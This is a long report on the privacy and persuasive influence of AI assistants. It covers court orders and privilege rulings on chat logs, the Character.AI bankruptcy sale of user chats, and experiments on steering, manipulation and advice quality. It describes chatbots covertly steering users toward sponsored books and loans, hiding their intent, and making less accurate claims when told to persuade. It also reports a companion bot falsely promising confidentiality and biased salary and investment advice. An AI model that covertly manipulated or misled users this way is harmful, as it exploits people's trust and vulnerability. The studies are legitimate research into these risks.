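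A court can also stop an operator from deleting chats. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' conversations as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. OpenAI told users that the order forced it to retain consumer ChatGPT content "going forward" and that it would return to its normal practices if its challenge succeeded. While the order was in force, someone with no part in the lawsuit who deleted a chat about her marriage could not count on its being erased within the usual 30 days.

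### Police, litigants and privilege

Operators' policies allow them to give chats to the authorities even without a legal order. OpenAI may do so if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that a user has violated its terms or the law. Anthropic's July policy allows disclosure in response to enforceable government requests, and also when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or enforce its terms.

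However, investigators can sometimes obtain chats without going through the company that runs the assistant. In November 2025, FBI agents searched the Dallas home of Bradley Heppner, whom federal prosecutors were pursuing for fraud. According to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026), they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He had created them after receiving a grand jury subpoena, to prepare for talks with his lawyers. Deleting the chats from Anthropic's servers would not have stopped agents from seizing the copies in his home.

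Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged. Privilege keeps certain communications, such as those with a lawyer or therapist, out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the exchanges with Claude did not qualify. According to *No Privilege for AI*, a post on the legal blog Day on Torts, they failed at least two of the three requirements and probably all of them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's terms on keeping and disclosing chats made it hard to call the exchanges confidential.

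The judge also rejected protection under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation. Heppner's lawyers had conceded that they did not direct him to use Claude.

A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* dates to the same day. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that *Warner* was a civil case and that the ChatGPT user was representing herself. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because someone without a lawyer has to prepare her own case, so her notes are more like a lawyer's working papers than Heppner's were.

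Commentators disagree about how far *Heppner* reaches. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that using AI does not automatically waive privilege, because the judge applied ordinary principles to particular facts. Washington Legal Foundation lists several questions the ruling left open, including what happens if a lawyer tells the client to use the tool or if the tool is not public. But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business services.

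The invented woman has no lawyer yet and is not preparing for a trial. In a US divorce, her husband's lawyer could generally demand relevant documents, which would probably include her message. If she had asked a lawyer the same question, that conversation would usually have been privileged. The debt itself would not be secret in either case, because privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer, not the underlying facts.

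This difference is the basis of the case for an "AI privilege". Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens access to legal help through AI tools. They ask whether a defendant who talks to his lawyer through an AI translator would lose his protection. A broader argument is that courts protect conversations with lawyers and therapists because people will not speak frankly if their words can later become evidence. People who turn to an assistant because they can't afford a professional need to speak just as frankly, but they don't get that protection.

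One objection to a privilege for conversations with assistants is that existing privileges come with obligations. Lawyers and therapists have a duty to keep confidences and can lose their licences, but no such duty or licensing applies to an assistant. Another objection is that people use assistants for almost everything, so a general privilege would shield plans for fraud from courts along with questions about illness, and courts would lose evidence that no other witness could supply. Operators might also try to invoke the privilege when users or their families sue them, unless the law gave the right to the user alone.

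A narrow legal privilege is easier to defend than a broad one. It could cover requests for legal, medical or psychological help, be held by the user, and apply only to services that promise not to read chats, train on them or disclose them voluntarily. Most consumer services do not meet this last condition today, though it would help users who never go to court more than the other conditions would.

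### When the company is sold

Character.AI, a companion service that offers conversations with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Although it is not a general assistant, its bankruptcy is the clearest example so far of what can happen to what users have confided when an operator runs out of money.

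Character.AI's users had reasons to expect their disclosures to stay private. The company's privacy policy said that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". One of its chatbots went further. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts that during a test by consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A model can generate such a promise without being able to make the operator keep it.

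Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI user data, according to Giella (2026), *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The data included chats with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, along with users' profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged. The states complained that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

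Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and many of the states wanted a privacy ombudsman to advise the court, but on 30 October the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary of press reports. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract omitted all nine conditions the states had proposed. In mid-November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, bid $10 million. Its offer depended on a court order transferring the chats without further consent, and the promises on users' privacy would end at closing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

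Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. That is little more than $1 per account, and it also covers the app and the models. Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, but that no under-18 accounts or their data would transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close the sale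 around 31 December.

Excluding minors meets one of the states' main objections, and many adults presumably want to keep their chats. But the only protection for those adults in the announcement is the buyer's stated commitment to high privacy standards, which is weaker than a duty written into the sale order. Excluding accounts also cannot solve the problem Jones raises, that the company may have built its models, which are part of the sale, from data it had no legal right to collect.

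Users of general assistants have agreed to similar terms. Under their policies, both OpenAI and Anthropic can transfer personal data in a bankruptcy or sale, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has the same clause as the US version. OpenAI may also disclose the data to the other parties while they are examining a deal, so a company that decides not to buy the business could already have seen some users' personal data.

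## How influence in a conversation differs from influence by broadcast

Broadcast content, such as an article, a television advert or a leaflet, is written in advance and sent unchanged to many people. An assistant can deliver the same facts and sales pitch, but can also adapt them to the person. Suppose a lender wants to sell loans that combine several debts into one. It could buy a television advert, or pay an assistant's operator a commission on every loan. A man whose working hours have just been cut sees the advert one evening, and the next day asks the assistant what to do about his credit cards.

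If a man considering a loan to consolidate his credit card debts thinks the interest rate looks high, an advert can't respond. An AI assistant can admit that the rate is high and show him how much his monthly payment would fall. It can also use what he has told it. If he has mentioned dreading letters from his card companies, it can point out that he would get only one a month.

Rival lenders, debt charities and journalists can see and criticise the advert, but only he sees the assistant's reply. A search engine would have given him a list of options, while the assistant may recommend just one. Viewers can usually tell where a programme ends and an advert begins, but the assistant explains how interest works and recommends the loan in the same voice.

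Any of these differences could help with steering, which means moving a user towards a choice that serves the operator or a sponsor. The experiments below isolate only some of these differences.

| What a conversation does | Tested separately? |
|---|---|
| Answers objections | Partly. Trials compare whole conversations with fixed messages, which often differ in length as well |
| Adapts to what the user has revealed | Yes for facts collected beforehand, but not for confided troubles |
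| Takes place in private, with nobody to contradict it | No. Two of the studies kept outside sources away from all participants |
| Gives one answer and not a list | Not with people. One study tested how models respond when a user asks for a table |
| Mixes advice with promotion in one voice | Partly. Trials have added labels and warnings, but have not moved the promotion out of the conversation |

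### Conversations compared with fixed messages

The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. The conversation moved opinion further than the message did, by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. This implies that the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

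A short fixed message therefore had about 70% of the effect of a conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained far more information than 200 words could, so their extra effect may not come from answering objections. The models were most persuasive when they made the most factual claims. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible, but it could also make them less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were rated accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

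A second set of experiments also suggests that the volume of information matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat champion debaters by 4.1 points, even after the debaters had practised against them. But when the researchers limited a model to replies of about 50 words, sent at human speed, its advantage disappeared. Listeners were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

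If volume explains most of the gap, conversation should lose its advantage over fixed messages that people spend longer reading. Two health trials suggest that it does. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) studied 915 US adults who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Some talked to a chatbot and others read a single AI-written message. Both were tailored to details such as age and gender and took at least three minutes. Each raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. The trial found no significant difference between the chatbot and the message, but it was too small to show that they were equally effective.

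The other trial comes closer to testing whether answering objections helps. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents whose children had not had the vaccine, or who were unsure whether they had. The researchers gave two chatbots each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Even with this information, neither chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate more than government leaflets did, and after 45 days only the leaflets had a detectable effect.

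A conversation's influence also depends on its subject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either one-sided information cards or a conversation with a Gemini model that had a hidden goal. The model was most effective in finance, where it was more likely than the cards to reverse people's view of an investment and to get them to stake a bonus on it. It was least effective in health, where, without an instruction to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference for a supplement. If this pattern holds for real decisions, it is more worrying for an AI company to earn commission on loans than on vitamins.

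These results may not carry over to behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested 14,779 UK adults and found that conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But filling a conversation with information, the approach that changed opinions most, raised signing least. The 3-point advantage of conversation over a fixed message is therefore a poor guide to how many more people would take out a loan.

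### What personal data adds

An assistant can adapt to what a user says in conversation and to facts the operator already holds. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the use of such facts by giving models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it. Some versions also used nine demographic and political details to train the model or select its replies. This personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. An operator's routine training decisions can apparently matter several times more than what it knows about a user's age or politics.

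However, the models without this information could still adapt to what people told them during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of having the information beforehand, not the effect of adapting.

This may explain why personal data has made more difference to the persuasiveness of fixed messages than to that of conversations. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones and affected people's willingness to pay or donate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so an operator that guesses wrongly about a user may lose influence.

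Studies of personalised persuasion in live conversation have produced mixed results. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites a debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and others (2025) in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. But a comparison with humans doesn't show how much the details contributed. The paper also describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received no personalised replies, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

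Yazan and colleagues had 407 people judge an invented city's flood-defence budget with the help of an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant was less persuasive than a plain version when it related its points to the person's job or hobbies, and also when it added praise and emojis. When it did both, it was as persuasive as the plain version but no more so. In its personalised replies, the assistant said it was drawing on the person's background, which may have put people off. An assistant that used the same facts without mentioning them might do better.

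A friendly manner may make people feel closer to an assistant without making them easier to influence. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave.

There is also little evidence on how personal data affects persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only one study that explicitly tested personalisation. Experiments since then have mostly used opinions, demographics, jobs and hobbies, which are much less revealing than what people tell an assistant about their debts or their marriage.

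### The Princeton experiments on sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested commercial steering directly in two experiments with 2,012 US ebook readers. The Princeton researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and analysis plans in advance. Each participant chose a book to receive afterwards from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Software secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

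The first experiment, in January 2026, had three versions. One was a search page with the sponsored books at the top, and another was a chatbot that showed books in a row, with the sponsored one first but described neutrally. The third looked the same as the second, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The second experiment, in February, tested two more persuasive chatbots. One had "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books and a warning that it would promote some products, while the other had instructions to hide its intent. The researchers ran every chatbot on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between the models.

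| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
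| Persuasion with concealed intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing search with chat raised the share of participants who chose sponsored books by only 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by a further 34.4 points. The layout, the catalogue and the models stayed the same, so the operator's instructions made the difference. A company could make the same change to an assistant by editing its system prompt, without changing the interface users see. The experiments show what operators could do, but they don't show what ChatGPT, which now carries adverts, does in practice.

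The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also added caveats to the other books and described them briefly and flatly. These two tactics were stronger predictors of readers choosing a sponsored book than anything the chatbots said in favour of the sponsored books. The next strongest predictor was linking a book to the reader's stated tastes. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these are associations, not proven causes. They do suggest that checking an assistant's claims about a sponsored product would miss much of the steering. In the loan example, everything the assistant said about the loan could be true while it mentioned free debt advice in only half a sentence.

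One possible defence against sponsored recommendations is to make the assistant describe every option on the same terms. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier test in which most of 23 models, after a mild nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. The paper reports that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This is useful, but users have to suspect a problem before they would try it, and the study measured the models' replies, not people's choices.

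Few people in the Princeton experiments suspected anything. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. A person's detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias, but their answers were about 80% accurate. The low average score of 17.9% therefore mostly reflects people who noticed nothing. The score is harder to interpret for the labelled chatbot, because some participants may not have thought of labelled promotion as bias.

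After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction, since people who had been steered to a book valued it as much as others valued theirs. But around two-thirds of participants took the dollar, even though the books typically cost seven times as much. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they got, and such choices are presumably easy to influence.

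The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between their book and cash. In the three persuasion versions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, though it amounts to about one in seven of those who had kept their book. The share did not fall significantly in the search version, so people seem to mind promotion more when it comes from something that has been advising them.

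### Why labels did so little

The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Labels may still have some effect, since the published standard errors suggest the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran in separate experiments a few weeks apart, which makes chance differences between the two groups harder to rule out. Even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of participants choosing sponsored books.

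A political experiment suggests that a better warning might include the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points. A prominent notice that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference (13.1 points), which is unsurprising because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. For them, the effect was half as large (6.3 points).

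The Princeton participants also knew that the chatbot would promote products, but their warning worked less well. The content of the warnings is a plausible reason, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. People can learn from a "Sponsored" label which book someone has paid to promote, but not that the chatbot will also play down the others. The political warning showed people how the chatbot would try to persuade them, so they could discount its arguments as they read them. In the loan example, the man would learn from a comparable notice that the assistant earns a commission and has instructions to favour the loan over other ways of dealing with his debt.

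Few companies would volunteer such a notice. People who saw the full instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A warning can also damage a system's reputation without protecting its users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, warnings that an assistant tended to flatter users slightly lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

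### Broadcast reaches more people

Broadcast also persuades, and it can reach people who would never talk to a chatbot. This is a strong objection to worrying about the influence of conversation in political campaigns. If a fixed message moves each reader by 7 points and a conversation moves each person by 10, the message needs to reach only about 1.4 times as many people to have the same total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that reach can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion. Their participants were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long.

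The objection is weaker for assistants because users start the conversation, often when they are about to make a decision. With one change to the system prompt of a service with a billion users, an operator could also affect as many people as a national advertising campaign, and each of them would still get a personal reply.

Broadcasts are also easier to police. A regulator who sees a misleading advert has seen what everyone else saw. An assistant might describe the same loan differently to every borrower, and each description might look reasonable on its own. Outsiders could pose as customers and look for a pattern, but Salvi and colleagues point out that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs.

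No experiment described here measures how much this privacy adds to an assistant's influence. The Princeton researchers asked participants not to look the books up online, and Akbulut and colleagues prevented participants in their manipulation study from leaving the browser window. Both restrictions had good reasons, but they meant that participants weren't free to check the advice elsewhere. The results may therefore overstate an assistant's influence on people who compare sources, though they may be about right for people who don't.

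### Steering someone who has just disclosed a vulnerability

The Princeton participants were choosing a cheap book from a system they had never used, in one session of about 11 minutes, and had no reason to confide distress. Someone asking an assistant about debt may have been talking with it for months and may have much more to lose. The higher stakes could make that person more careful, but familiarity could make them less careful. In the study of relationship advice, people became more willing to follow a chatbot's suggestions over the five days, but that chatbot was not being used to sell anything.

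*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In the study, 233 people considered imagined dilemmas about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to a neutral assistant and others to one with a hidden aim. In the emotional dilemmas, 42.3% of responses shifted to a harmful option with the hidden-aim assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The gap was also wide for purchases, though the paper gives two different figures for the neutral assistant (28.3% and 35.8%). Giving the hidden-aim assistant a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference to these shifts. About 86% of people in the emotional dilemmas found the hidden-aim assistant helpful, nearly the same share as for the neutral one.

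But the dilemmas were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. They were right to exclude them, but the study therefore leaves out the people who matter most to this question.

The effect could plausibly go in either direction. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to move to harmful purchases, and someone in distress may accept the first offer of relief. But participants stuck to a good initial choice more often in the emotional dilemmas than in the financial ones. People may be harder to persuade about leaving a partner, where they have strong feelings, than about choosing a loan or treatment, where they know little. The flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues fits this. Most people who had first accepted the experts' recommendation on that unfamiliar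 subject rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used.

Researchers could test whether confiding in an assistant makes people easier to steer. Steering a distressed person into a bad loan would be unethical, but volunteers could choose between two equally good free services with an assistant that secretly favours one. Half would discuss a real worry with the assistant before choosing, and half afterwards. If more of those who confided first chose the favoured service, the disclosure itself would have made them easier to steer.

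## Whether people follow the advice, and whether it is good

The experiments on steering measured what people chose during or just after a conversation, but personal guidance usually concerns what someone does later, such as booking a scan, asking for a rise or moving out. To find out whether people act on such guidance, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial with 2,302 adults in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

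Each participant picked health, careers or relationships, answered questions about that topic, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight of the nine randomly assigned groups, people discussed a problem of their own. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions across these eight groups. Some instructions stressed safety, some called for specific actions, and some included the participant's earlier answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later to report on their well-being and whether they had followed the advice.

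Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that it doesn't take much for people to say yes. Someone told to sleep more can honestly say yes after one early night, and someone told to see a doctor may have been about to book an appointment anyway. The trial relied on self-reports, so it can't show how much people changed.

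Giving the chatbot the participant's answers raised the rate at which people reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems and least likely on the most severe ones, where 62% still said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues also had a model rate the stakes of the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Their conclusion that users don't adjust to the stakes is a little too strong, because their estimate pointed towards less following at higher stakes and only narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, more than 60% reported following high-stakes advice.

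People who received advice about a problem had no lasting gain in well-being compared with people who chatted about hobbies. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies, so people who act on suggestions may be more ready to make changes. Well-being is also a crude measure of advice, because someone who asks how to challenge a payslip, for example, mainly wants the money.

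Little of the advice appeared dangerous. A second model screened every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. A later manual check found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of replies, and without the screening 22 participants would have seen such advice. However, the professionals who rated the examples used to train the screening model often disagreed about what was harmful. The low rate therefore depends on a debatable standard. Ordinary users of GPT-4o had no such filter.

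The model dates from May 2024, and its successors may give better advice, be more persuasive, or both. The trial also had no group that talked to a human adviser. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's medical advice than a physician's. Those experiments mostly measured intentions, so it remains unclear how often people act on each kind of advice.

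### Health: good answers that do not reach the user

Most people say they follow the advice, so its quality matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 UK adults acted out written medical scenarios, one of them about a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

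When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

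In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. On average, the models therefore scored about 26 points lower when they had to rely on what participants told them. Participants' final answers scored at least another 34 points lower because they left out correct suggestions.

Part of the trouble was that participants didn't know which details mattered. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than the models at telling which were correct. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms,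 but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A reply can also contain the right advice but make it hard to find. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a dizzy user who receives a long answer covering several possible actions. The user first needs to answer a question about their other symptoms, but that question comes at the very end.

The press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) presents chatbots as less helpful than search engines. That is fair for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care, which matters more to a patient. The participants in the trial were also acting, and the models date from 2024. Newer models score higher on medical exams, but exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the models in the trial.

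### How often assistants miss emergencies

Tests of newer systems mostly leave out the human user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026 does triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 cases and tested each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but rated more than half of the emergencies as less urgent than doctors did. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

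The "more than half" figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about only four cases, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The cases covered two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. The model also had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six other leading models the basic version of each case in several formats.

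| Format for the four emergencies | Answers rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, answered freely | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, answered with a letter | 21% |

The 50% matters because free answers are closest to how people use an assistant, but it is less alarming than it looks. Every answer behind it told the patient to get care the same day, which the scorers counted as care within 24 to 48 hours because the scale had no same-day option. Same-day care is much safer than a two-day wait, though it could still be too slow for someone struggling to breathe. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care also depended on something the patient had to check or report, which a single-message test can't follow up.

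Doctors disagree about the right answers too. One doctor reviewed 15 of the hardest answers across all 60 cases and agreed with the official urgency level in only six. The evidence justifies concern about less obvious emergencies, but not a general claim that assistants miss half of them.

### Money: sound habits and poor responses to shocks

Financial advice is easier to evaluate over the long term, because researchers can simulate what would happen to someone who followed it. Taha Choukhmane of MIT, Tim de Silva of Stanford and two colleagues did this in a 2026 working paper, *AI Financial Advice*. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), the economists asked 1,000 people to write three prompts describing their situation, asking how much to save and asking how to invest. They then simulated lives from age 22 to 90, with random shocks. At each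 stage, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash prompts from people in similar situations, turned the replies into decisions and carried the results into the next stage.

The models gave mostly orthodox advice, which was to save while working, hold diversified stock funds and move towards safer assets after age 45. Most simulated people over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) contrasts this with the people who wrote the prompts, about 40% of whom had less than $10,000 in savings. This comparison overstates how much the advice would help, because the simulated people follow every instruction for decades, which real people don't do.

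The advice was worst after a shock. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that the models' advice to people who had lost a job was to cut back too sharply, even if they had savings. People save partly so that they can keep up their spending when their income falls. Someone with a year's expenses in the bank who followed this advice might give up a car they need for interviews. This is a serious weakness, because many people would ask for help when they lose a job. The models' advice also let the balance between stocks and safer assets drift, and had retired people spending their savings too slowly.

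The wording of a question changed the advice. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people with high literacy, a difference of nearly $50,000. Prompts from people who had never asked AI for financial advice led to nearly 6% less than prompts from people who had, a difference of almost $100,000. More detailed prompts improved the advice on saving and spending but didn't fix the drifting investments.

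Women's prompts also led to about 4% less wealth than men's. The gap is nearly $60,000 in MIT Sloan's May release and roughly $50,000 in Vereckey's later article. About two-thirds of it came from how people wrote. Women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used "strategy" and "crypto". To isolate the rest of the gap, the economists added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical prompts, and the models recommended fewer stocks to women.

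Advice that leads to less wealth isn't always worse, because stocks carry more risk and some people have good reasons to avoid it. But nothing in the models' advice showed that it was adjusted for sex, so a woman who would gladly have taken the risk couldn't object to the adjustment. The wealth gap for people new to AI advice is harder to defend as caution, because it came from advice to save less.

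The models often named products that nobody had asked about. Vanguard products appeared in 6% of replies, though fewer than 0.4% of prompts mentioned the company. De Silva considers such recommendations reasonable but notes that developers may have an incentive to promote certain products.

### Work: different salaries for the same candidate

The salary a language model advises a user to ask for can depend on the user's sex. Aleksandra Sorokovikova, Pavel Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked models what salary a job applicant should request, changing only details such as the applicant's sex. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 suggested $400,000 for a male medical specialist in Denver and $280,000 for an otherwise identical woman.

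The gap in that example may not be typical. Stuart Geiger and colleagues sent 98,800 prompts to several versions of ChatGPT for *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) and found smaller differences by sex. The suggested salary varied more with the model version and with whether the employee or the employer was asking. A candidate could therefore get a different figure after a routine update, with no sign that the model had changed.

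A person's nationality or sex can also affect which jobs a model suggests. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), Abel Salinas and colleagues found that ChatGPT and LLaMA tended to suggest lower-paid jobs for Mexican workers and secretarial work for women. Those models are now old, but the problem is still relevant because an assistant with memory may know a user's sex or nationality from earlier conversations and could adjust a salary figure even if the user mentions neither in the current one.

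Users can't easily tell when a suggested figure is too low. Someone who asks for $280,000 and gets it may think the advice was excellent. In the AI Security Institute's trial, people followed career advice less often than health advice, but 64.8% still said they had followed the career advice.

### Relationships: better than the top-voted reply

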